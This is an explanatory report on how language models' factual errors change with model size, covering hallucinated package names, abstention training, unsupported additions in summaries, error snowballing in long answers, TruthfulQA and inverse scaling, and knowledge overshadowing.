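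Even a low rate creates a security risk, because an attacker can register an invented package name and publish malicious code under it. The five models had 104 invented names in common. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least 23 names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

### Training on one unanswerable problem

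If models often recognise a faulty question but answer it anyway, a little training might be enough to stop them. Li and Gu showed this in November 2026 with a single problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing.

Their method needs no answer key:

1. One copy of the model receives the problem with the instruction to answer if possible and abstain if not. This copy never changes.
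2. A second copy sees the problem without the instruction and writes 32 attempts.
3. At each token of those attempts, a program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the second copy to reduce the difference, measured as

   Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

   where p(v) is the second copy's probability for token v, q(v) is the first copy's, and the sum covers every possible token. The result is zero when the copies agree.
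4. Steps 2 and 3 happen ten times, always with the same problem.

The second copy gradually learns to behave as if it had received the instruction. Li and Gu then tested it without the instruction on 744 new questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Qwen3 model | Correct abstention | False abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 53.5% → 64.1% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 84.7% → 83.8% |
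| 4 billion | 47.0% → 86.1% | 0% → 3.2% | 90.6% → 87.1% |
| 8 billion | 47.8% → 85.9% | 0% → 2.6% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

False abstention is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the training produced about 158 more correct abstentions and 12 fewer correct answers. The gain far outweighs the loss on this test, where more than half the questions are unanswerable. If losing a correct answer is as bad as giving an unsupported one, the training is worthwhile when at least about 8% of users' questions are unanswerable.

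The training mainly changed whether the model abstained after identifying missing information. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model identified the missing information in its reasoning for nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but still answered 43% of those. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. A classifier trained on the original model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after the training. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate to the payphone problem and trained on that version instead, correct abstention did not improve.

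Other training can also make a small model abstain well. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that matched or beat much larger ones on unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning aimed at abstention. But a model can learn to abstain based on the wrong cue. When Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to abstain on their questions about homes, its rate of correct abstention rose from 27% to 83%. A version trained on the text alone reached 86%, so the model had probably learned which phrasings tend to go with unanswerable questions.

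Li and Gu tested their method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and longer training gradually made the models abstain too often on hard science questions. The method also requires a model that already detects that something is wrong. Most models seem to detect nothing wrong with a plausible npm package name that doesn't exist, so this training probably wouldn't help with those. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the registry, whatever the model's size.

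## Unsupported additions in summaries and long answers

A model summarising a document doesn't need to have stored the facts, but it can still misread the document or add something that isn't there. In the model families with results at several sizes, such errors mostly fall steeply up to a few billion parameters and only slightly after that. Size matters more for long answers written from memory. Larger models make fewer false claims in these answers, although their error rate still rises as the answer goes on.

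### Why a true addition counts as an error

A summary of the article about the mayor who resigned contradicts the article if it says the council dismissed her, and adds to it if it mentions her two terms in office. Many automatic checkers make the same distinction. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes checkers that decide whether a text follows from its source, contradicts it or does neither, which is where additions belong. Older measures such as ROUGE are poor at catching factual errors because they count the words that two texts share, and changing "The mayor resigned on Monday" to "The mayor resigned on Tuesday" replaces only one word.

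A true addition counts as an error because people read a summary to learn what the document contains. If a lawyer asks for a summary of a contract and the model adds a notice period that is standard in such contracts, the lawyer will assume that this contract includes one. The model also draws such additions from memory, which can be wrong, and nothing in the summary shows which sentences came from memory.

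Comparing a summary with its source is also much easier than checking a statement against everything known about the world. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a public ranking from a company that sells error-detection software, tests models on summaries partly for this reason.

The rule is strict, since some additions do no harm. Few readers would mind if a summary called Paris the capital of France when the article only mentioned Paris. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) calls such additions "benign" and separates them from unwanted errors. Human reviewers checked 750 summaries of 75 articles, chosen because automatic checkers disagreed about them. The reviewers found an unwanted error in 396 summaries and nothing worse than a benign addition in another 84.

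### Summaries at different model sizes

Ravichander and colleagues had 14 models summarise 1,278 news articles. They used GPT-3.5 to split each summary into claims and check whether the article supported them. In the Llama 2 family, the share of unsupported claims was 4% at 7 billion parameters and 3% at both 13 and 70 billion. In Llama 3, it fell from 4% at 8 billion to 2% at 70 billion. But GPT-3.5's labels matched human labels on only 91 of 100 claims, so its errors could easily produce differences of a point or two.

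They also labelled by hand 100 of the errors from the models that did best overall. Of these, 83 misstated something in the article, often by naming the wrong person or action. The other 17 were additions, 11 of them from one model, OLMo 7B. They concluded that most additions come from smaller models.

Seventeen errors are weak evidence for that claim. OLMo 7B does seem prone to unsupported additions, which made up 46% of another 50 of its errors. But the other models, including a Llama 2 and a Mistral model of the same size, produced only six additions between them, so something in OLMo's training is a more likely cause than its size.

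Vectara's ranking covers more sizes. Vectara gave each model the same short documents to summarise, and a program called HHEM checked whether each summary was consistent with its source. These are the results for five families in August 2025, based on the 831 documents that every model summarised.

| Family | Sizes, billions of parameters | Summaries with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 25.2%, 15.8%, 7.0%, 2.8%, 4.2%, 3.0%, 4.3% |
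| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 3.7%, 4.4%, 2.7%, 3.0%, 2.2%, 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 5.3%, 3.7%, 2.8%, 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 5.4%, 5.0%, 3.9% |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 11.3%, 10.5%, 5.9% |

In Qwen2.5, errors fell by almost 90% between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and then stopped falling. The 72-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 7-billion one, with errors in 36 summaries rather than 23, but that difference could be due to chance. Llama 2 improved up to 70 billion parameters, so the size at which improvement stops varies between families. It makes sense that improvement stops, because the task needs careful reading and hardly any stored facts.

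Training can matter as much as size. Qwen3 0.6B is about as small as the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but 3.7% of its summaries contained an error, compared with 25.2% for the Qwen2.5 model. The newer training recipe reduced errors nearly as much as making the old model 14 times larger. The two models' summaries averaged 65 and 73 words, so neither model scored well by copying text into unusually short summaries.

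In late 2025 Vectara moved to a harder test of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Under the new instructions, the model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge. Error rates rose, especially on longer and more technical articles. GPT-5 had errors in 1.4% of summaries on the old test when set to reason at length, but in more than 10% on the new test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also exceeded 10% on the new test. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper and presumably much smaller model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%.

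One possible reason is that models trained to think draw more inferences, which count as errors under the new instructions even when they are sound. The old test gave mixed evidence about thinking. DeepSeek-R1 had a far higher error rate than DeepSeek-V3 (14.3% against 3.9%), but GPT-5 had a lower rate when it thought at length than on its minimal setting (1.4% against 4.9%).

There is little controlled evidence on how model size affects unsupported additions in summaries. The model families in the table come closest to a controlled comparison, but their developers may have changed more than size from one model to the next. All the results also depend on a single automatic checker.

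### What automatic checkers miss

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested how well such checkers agree with people. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good summaries a checker passes and the share of bad ones it flags. Guessing scores 50%. Among checkers that judge whole summaries, an open version of HHEM averaged 66% across four sets of human labels, and the best, GPT-4o with a carefully written prompt, averaged 77%.

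A checker with this accuracy can detect a fall from 25% to 3%, but it is unreliable for ranking models with similar rates. Tamber and colleagues compared Vectara's ranking of ten models with one based on human labels for the 75 difficult articles. Of the 45 possible pairs, 16 were in opposite order in the two rankings.

Their own method, FaithJudge, gives the judging model nine other summaries of the same article, along with the errors people found in them. This raised balanced accuracy on the difficult articles to 84% and cut the number of reversed pairs to six. It works only for articles whose summaries people have already labelled. FACTS Grounding, another leaderboard, combines the verdicts of three models from different companies because a judge may favour its own summaries.

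Benign additions remain hard to detect. FaithJudge flagged 81% of the summaries with unwanted errors but only 40% of those with only benign additions. A model that stores more facts will more often add something true, and a checker that has the same facts may not flag it. Part of the measured improvement with size could therefore come from additions being true more often, rather than from models adding less.

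### Checking a long answer claim by claim

An answer written from memory has no source document, so a checker has to find its own evidence. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used Claude with web search for this:

1. Claude splits the answer into the smallest claims that it can check separately.
2. It marks which words of the answer express each claim.
3. It searches the web and labels the claim as supported or unsupported. Claims that it can't decide are left out.

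The invented sentence "The engineer Ada Brook was born in Leeds in 1931 and designed three bridges" contains four claims: Brook's profession, birthplace, year of birth and number of bridges. If the evidence supports all but the year, the error rate is 25%.

This method treats a wrong middle name and a wrong cause of death as equally serious. It also counts a true claim as unsupported if the checker finds no evidence for it, which is most likely for obscure subjects. Nobody compared Claude's labels in this experiment with human judgement.

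Error rates depend heavily on the subject of the answer. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of seven models answering without web search, shows error rates of about 1–6% for explanations of concepts and 4–38% for biographies. Biographies consist largely of names and dates, which a model must have stored.

Model size makes more difference in biographies than in summaries. In the tests by Ravichander and colleagues, the share of unsupported claims in biographies fell from 45% for Llama 3 8B to 35% for the 70B model, while in summaries it fell by 2 points. The larger model also attempted more of the biographies, so it didn't improve by declining the hard ones.

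### How one false claim leads to another

In a long answer, as in a citation, an early error can lead to later ones. One of Ravichander and colleagues' prompts asks whether 7411 is a prime number, with a yes or no first and the factors if the answer is no. The number is prime, so a model that begins with "no" then has to give factors that don't exist, and the most likely continuation is an invented multiplication. Researchers call this snowballing. A model may do it even when it would recognise the second error as false if asked about it separately.

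Chakrabarti measured how often this seems to happen in ordinary long answers. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with thinking off, on 401 open-ended prompts from the LongFact++ benchmark. He compared the chance of an unsupported claim right after another unsupported one with the chance right after a supported one. He kept only answers with both kinds of claim, to exclude topics missing entirely from the model's knowledge.

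| Qwen3 model | Unsupported, after a supported claim | Unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti bases the claim that errors snowball faster in larger models on the relative risk in the last column. Both error rates behind that ratio fall as models grow, but the ratio rises because the rate after a supported claim falls faster. For the smallest model, that rate was already 74%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The gap between the two rates grew from 6 to 20 percentage points between the two smallest models and then stayed at about 21.

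The 8-billion-parameter model was less likely than the smallest model to make a false claim, and its runs of errors were also shorter. In Chakrabarti's counts, the first unsupported claim in an answer was immediately followed by an average of 2.2 more in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 6.0 more in the smallest.

The comparison doesn't establish that the first error causes the second, because neighbouring claims are often about the same thing. A model that has learned about a scientist's discoveries but little about her childhood will probably get several childhood details wrong in a row, even if none of those errors influences the others. Keeping only mixed answers removes differences between topics, but it doesn't remove gaps like this within a topic.

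### Does the end of an answer get worse?

Chakrabarti also measured how error changes between the beginning and end of an answer, in 11 models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 families. The largest had 32 billion parameters. He fitted a curve to the claims in each set of answers:

log-odds of a supported claim = β₀ + β₁ × position + u

Position runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and u allows some answers to be better than others throughout. From the curve he calculated the error rate at the start and the percentage by which it grew. Multiplying the two gives the rise in percentage points, and adding that rise to the starting rate gives the error rate at the end, which the paper's headline figures leave out. These are the results on LongFact++:

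| Qwen3 model | Error at start | Error at end | Rise, points | Rise, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% |

The relative rise in errors from the start to the end of an answer is about 11 times greater in the largest model than in the smallest. In percentage points, the rise roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, though it peaks at 4 billion parameters and then shrinks somewhat. The largest model still makes far fewer errors at the end of an answer than the smallest makes at the start.

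The larger the model, the less reliably the opening of an answer predicts the accuracy of the rest. In answers from the 32-billion-parameter model, about one in nine of the first few claims is unsupported, but by the end the rate is more than one in four. With the smallest model, a reader can already tell from the opening how unreliable the answer is.

Part of the growth in the relative rise comes from the larger model's lower starting error rate. The relative rise was 87% at 4 billion parameters and 153% at 32 billion. If position had affected the odds of an error equally in both models, the lower starting rate alone would have raised it to about 128%. Starting rates also affect the paper's largest figure, a 39-fold growth in the relative rise. That figure comes from biographies, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model started with 90% of its claims unsupported, so its error rate could rise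 by at most 11% in relative terms.

The other two benchmarks are less favourable to large models than LongFact++. In biographies, the error rate at the end of answers fell from about 99% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 46% for the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the largest, at 36%, but the uncertainty is wide enough that this reversal may be chance. WildHallucinations asks about things that came up in real conversations with chatbots, and Chakrabarti used just 48 subjects from it. On these subjects, the error rate at the start of answers fell from 89% for the smallest model to 45% for the largest, which is 50 times larger, while the error rate at the end fell only from about 92% to 85%.

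Accuracy may decline over the course of an answer because answers begin with well-known facts and end with obscure ones. A biography usually opens with the person's profession and gets to minor awards later. Larger models have stored more of the well-known facts, so the openings of their answers improve first. The fitted curve can't rule out this explanation because it adjusts for differences between answers but not for later claims being harder. Asking a model about each late claim in a separate question would help show how much of the decline comes from earlier errors.

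### Bias and risk

Chakrabarti's own explanation concerns how a model chooses among possible next words. He compared each model with a larger one, usually from the same family, which he called the oracle. For a possible next token x,

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O is the oracle's. The value is positive when the model rates the token more highly than the oracle does. Averaged over the model's own probabilities, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

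average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second part risk. Suppose a smaller model naming someone's birthplace gives Paris and Lyon 50% each, while the oracle gives Paris 80% and Lyon 20%. Then δ is −0.47 for Paris and 0.92 for Lyon. The average is 0.22, so the squared bias is 0.05, while the variance is 0.48, which means nearly all the disagreement is risk. The two models are fairly close on average, but half the time the smaller one will write "Lyon" and then continue as if that were true.

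A model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty, is the same whichever city has the highest probability under the oracle. Risk depends on the oracle's probabilities, so the model cannot detect it directly.

From 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, both bias and risk shrank, but bias shrank faster, so risk's share of the squared disagreement with Qwen3 32B rose from 31% to 49%. Qwen3 32B, the oracle, is a weak stand-in for the truth, since about a quarter of its own claims on LongFact++ were unsupported.

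Entropy and risk jump at the first unsupported claim. Entropy loses half of its increase within one token, while risk takes three to five tokens to do so. Chakrabarti argues that this leaves the model confident but prone to another error. The effect looks small by the next claim, since the answers contained roughly one claim per 30 tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, risk (measured as a standard deviation) settled about 9% above its earlier level and entropy about 10% above its own, so the model also remained slightly more uncertain than before.

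### Reducing risk during generation

Chakrabarti then tested whether lowering the risk would prevent errors. The oracle ran alongside the model. Whenever the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, a program adjusted the model's probabilities for about two tokens:

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

μ is the average of δ. The first term in the exponent makes tokens less likely the further their δ is from that average, and λ sets the strength of this effect. The second term keeps the average unchanged. The adjustment therefore reduces risk, typically by half, without changing bias.

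In six models from three families, this removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. For Qwen3 14B, the error rate fell from 22% to 9%. The answers stayed the same length and contained about as many claims, so the models had not simply become vaguer. In the Qwen3 and Olmo models, adjustments meant to increase risk gave little or no benefit, which suggests the direction of the change matters.

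Chakrabarti acknowledges that these figures are an upper limit. He chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and Olmo tests used only about 20 answers each. The method also requires running a larger model at every step, and a user who has that model could ask it the question directly. Because the program intervened throughout the answer, it may have prevented ordinary errors as well as ones that followed from earlier errors.

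A second version was meant to isolate the follow-on errors. The program adjusted only the tokens between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21–60% of the second errors. But Chakrabarti had selected answers in which the second claim was unsupported, so almost any change to the text could only improve the result. In the earlier table, the 8-billion-parameter model followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time without any adjustment. The adjustment prevented 33–39% of its second errors, which is no better than one might expect from letting it write the claim again. The right comparison would be a second attempt without the adjustment.

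### Semantic entropy after the first error

If errors tend to come in runs, a warning at each one would be useful. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers disagree in meaning, is a common way to produce such warnings. If a share p_g of the answers falls into group g, with one group for each meaning, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_g log p_g

The result is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups.

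Chakrabarti scored each claim in a long answer using 25 answers to the same prompt. A separate program sorted these by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim scored about 28–34% lower than the first one in the run. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore miss a larger share of these later claims, which were nearly four times as common as the first ones.

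Chakrabarti attributes the lower scores to the confident state that follows a first error, but the scoring method may be a simpler cause. If a model invents a minor award for a scientist and 24 of the 25 answers never mention it, those 24 fall into the same group. The semantic entropy is then only about 0.17, as if the model were nearly certain. An even split between answers supporting and contradicting the award would give 0.69. The averages in the experiment ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, which suggests that most of the answers fell into one group. Other answers are most likely to leave out later details. Asking the model many times whether the scientist won the award would test its uncertainty more fairly, because every reply would have to address the claim.

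## Errors that larger models make more often

Larger models predict text better, which can lead them to make more factual errors in two ways. They may repeat a falsehood that many people write, or give a well-known answer to a question whose right answer is less well known. Researchers call it "inverse scaling" when larger models do worse. The best-known examples involve models from 2020 to 2023, and some of these examples depend on how a test scores the failures of small models.

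### Common falsehoods and TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model answered, "You smash a mirror." The largest, 500 times its size, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Many people write that, so a model that imitates their writing well is likely to write it too. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods.

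Lin and colleagues' test has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. They wrote a first batch and dropped the questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as true if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They judged separately whether each answer was informative.

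These are the results for GPT-3, calculated from their shares of true and informative answers:

| GPT-3 model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 63.0% | 22.8% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 68.1% | 12.6% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 76.4% | 4.3% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 79.6% | 2.2% | 18.2% |

The share of false answers rose by about 17 percentage points as models grew, the result that made the test famous. But the share of answers that were both true and informative also rose slightly. The smallest model gave fewer false answers mainly because more than a fifth of its answers were true but uninformative. At every model size, about one in five informative answers was true.

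Even an error rate that stays flat as models grow is unusual, because larger models normally do better on factual questions. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models were more truthful on those versions. The misconceptions therefore seem to be the problem, not the phrasing. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the original questions, where a small model couldn't raise its score by giving an uninformative answer.

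Some questions were selected because the largest GPT-3 model got them wrong, which biased the results against that model. But this doesn't fully explain why larger models scored lower. On the 380 questions not selected this way, the average truth score (on a scale from 0 to 1) still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest.

Post-training soon changed this pattern. Anthropic trained one family of models to behave as if they had received a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. The largest of these models improved with size on the multiple-choice test, while the same family without this training showed the same inverse scaling as GPT-3. InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, also improved at the largest sizes, but slowly. Lin and colleagues extrapolated from its scores and calculated that a version with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, though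 they expected real progress to be faster.

In Shen's tests, scores rose with every increase in model size in all three families of post-trained models, reaching 79% for the largest Qwen2.5 model. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 48% from the original method, because Shen showed the models all the options together, while the original method compares the probability of each answer separately.

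### What a TruthfulQA score shows now

Seeing all the options makes guessing easier. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by the test's creators, explains that each question in the original format has one true answer and four or five false ones. Many of the answers paraphrase others, so a model can sometimes pick the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions, about the same as the best score in Shen's tests.

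Shen also found that the correct option always came first in the version Shen used, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing, but a model could still spot the odd one out. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from larger models being better at multiple-choice tests.

The test's creators now recommend a version with only two options. They report that the highest scorers on it are often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the style of some answers still reveals whether they are true. *Judging by the cover*, a University of Utah project, describes a simple classifier that separates true from false answers in this version without seeing the question. It uses only six features of the text, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the word count.

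AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, an entry in a Stanford database, lists the original multiple-choice test as not saturated, meaning it can still separate models. But the entry covers 150 models from the first version of a leaderboard for open models, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, and newer models may have trained on them.

The original inverse scaling clearly no longer holds for post-trained models on this test. It is less clear how often they repeat common falsehoods when they write their own answers, because the evidence that they improve with size comes from multiple-choice questions.

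### Memorised phrases

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. They measured scale mainly by the amount of computation used in training, which reflects both model size and data. Four of the tasks concern memorised phrases or facts:

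- Memo Trap asks for a changed ending to a familiar phrase. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that knows the saying well tends to write "fonder".
- Resisting Correction asks the model to copy a sentence that contains an odd word or a typing error. Larger models more often corrected it.
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. For example, it sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit.
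- NeQA adds "not" to ordinary questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options.

In most of these cases, the model has learned the usual fact or phrase and uses it where the prompt requires something else. This can cause a factual error if the prompt contains newer information than the training data.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters, on all 11 tasks. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose as the models grew. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout. The last column below shows the largest model's accuracy when the prompt included one worked example with step-by-step reasoning.

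| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 98.1% |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 89.0% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 71.4% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models have learned to do an easier task, such as reciting a saying, while the largest can sometimes ignore the easier task and do what the prompt asks. They did not test this explanation.

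Without reasoning, the largest model did worse than the smallest on all four tasks. But the smallest is a poor baseline, because it trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three trained on 780 billion. Among those three, the 540-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model only on NeQA and Redefine, and did better on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction.

Such errors can persist in stronger models. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model and worse than chance, although it was nearly perfect on some of the other prize tasks.

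### Knowledge overshadowing

A familiar fact can also displace a less familiar one when the prompt doesn't ask for anything unusual. When asked who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent association suppresses a rarer one that the model also saw in training.

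They study pairs of facts that share most of their wording but have different answers. Three quantities matter:

- Relative popularity, P, is the number of training examples of the popular fact divided by the number of the rare one.
- Relative length, L, is the number of shared and distinguishing tokens divided by the number of distinguishing tokens. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six are shared, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. A model that gives "singer" too little weight may name Kim Jong Un.
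- Model size, S, is the number of parameters.

The error rate, R, is how often the model gives the popular answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives that answer to the popular question, where the answer is correct.

One of the training sets has five statements about different events, all with the location "Dubai", and one about a company called Majorette moving its headquarters, with the location "Istanbul", so P is 5. The locations are made up, so the model can't know them from earlier training. If the trained model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai questions and 45% of the Istanbul ones, then R = 0.45 / 0.90 = 50%.

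The law consists of three formulas, each with the other two quantities held fixed:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The Greek letters and the terms with a subscript c are constants fitted to the data. Like the trend between accuracy and size in Li's data, these trends are log-linear and must eventually flatten.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the formulas using statements built from randomly chosen tokens, so no false statement in the data could cause the errors. They trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters until the models stopped improving. P ranged from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100. They then trained models on invented facts in ordinary English and used the same formulas to predict the error rates. The predictions had an average relative error of 8%, which is 4 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

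The evidence is stronger for popularity than for size. An earlier paper by much of the same team, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives exact results for five sizes of the open model Pythia on similar random-token data.

| Pythia model | P = 10 | P = 25 | P = 50 | P = 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
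| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

A tenfold increase in popularity raised the error rate by 22 to 61 points, while making the model about 17 times larger raised the average error rate by only 5 points. At the two highest popularity ratios, the largest model made fewer errors than the smallest. Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters had an average error rate of about 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size. Every model above 2.8 billion parameters in the 2025 experiments also came from outside the Pythia family.

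Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, but it covers only popularity and length. To explain the effect of model size, they argue that larger models compress information more efficiently, which may merge rare facts into popular ones, but they did not test this directly.

### Restoring the overshadowed word

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called CoDA, which changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no extra training:

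1. A program hides one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it.
2. If hiding a token barely changes the predictions, the model was probably giving it too little weight.
3. The program then scores each plausible next token by

   log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | prompt with the word hidden)

   and picks the highest. Tokens that appear as candidates only with the full prompt get a slightly different adjustment.

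When asked "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?", the Qwen chat model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose a model gives Bengio a probability of 0.60 and a suitable African researcher 0.20, and these become 0.70 and 0.02 when the word "African" is hidden. If each name's score is the log of its probability with the word divided by its probability without it, Bengio scores log(0.60 / 0.70) = −0.15 and the other researcher scores log(0.20 / 0.02) = 2.30, so the model names the other researcher.

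The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on four tests, first with the model always choosing its most likely token and then with CoDA.

| Test | Llama 2, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap proverbs | 28.8% → 41.9% | 31.3% → 42.5% |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5% → 26.8% | 12.6% → 27.7% |
| Invented dates of events | 41.4% → 65.0% | 39.5% → 61.2% |
| Random-token facts | 20.8% → 46.8% | 21.6% → 49.5% |

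The gains are large, but none of these tests measures knowledge of real facts. Memo Trap requires an altered proverb, and NQ-Swap supplies a passage with another name in place of the true answer. On both, an answer counts as correct if it follows the prompt, so CoDA might also make a model more likely to repeat a false claim in its prompt. Trying out hidden words also adds computation. Both models date from 2023.

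### Why larger models can still know more rare facts

The law may be consistent with the finding that larger models answer more questions about rare facts. Its error rate covers only pairs of competing facts, and most gains from size may come from facts with no strong competitor.

A larger model can make more overshadowing errors, in which it gives a popular answer instead of the correct rare one, and still fail less often overall. Suppose a test covers 1,000 rare facts, 100 of which compete with a popular one. A small model gives the popular answer for 40 of those 100 and lacks 630 of the other 900 facts, so it fails on 670 in all. A larger model gives the popular answer for 60 of the 100 but lacks only 270 of the other 900, so it fails on 330.

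The measure also counts only one kind of wrong answer. A small model that answers "Cairo" to the Istanbul question is wrong, but its answer doesn't raise R. A larger model can have a higher R and still get more of the rare questions right. A small model can score well by failing in a way the test doesn't penalise, as with the empty answers on TruthfulQA.

The experiments also miss much of the benefit of size. The random-token dataset had only 11,800 samples. At 2 bits per parameter, even the 160-million-parameter model could store about 27,000 bits per sample, so it probably had enough room for all of them. Models trained on web text have far more facts to store, so they benefit more from extra parameters. The largest model in these experiments is also less than a hundredth the size of the largest in Li's test of rare facts.

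Overshadowing is harder to identify in real text. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. Zhang and colleagues counted 431 mentions of the popular combination in the training data and none of the rare one. By that count, the model had no rarer fact to suppress, so the error may be a gap in its knowledge.

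Li's results don't rule out overshadowing in large models, because Li dropped questions on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one, and overshadowing could explain some of those failures. In explaining false references, Smith and colleagues predict the opposite trend, since they expect stored facts to interfere with each other less as models grow. Comparing several sizes of one current model family on real pairs of popular and rare facts would help settle the question.

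### Inverse scaling in the models of 2025–2026

The results on memorised phrases probably apply less to current models, many of which reason before they answer. In the PaLM tests, reasoning roughly doubled the largest model's accuracy on Memo Trap and NeQA. It helped much less in the two 7-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Llama 2's accuracy rose by about 1 point on Memo Trap proverbs and fell by 1 point on the invented dates. Neither study included a model trained to reason before answering, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

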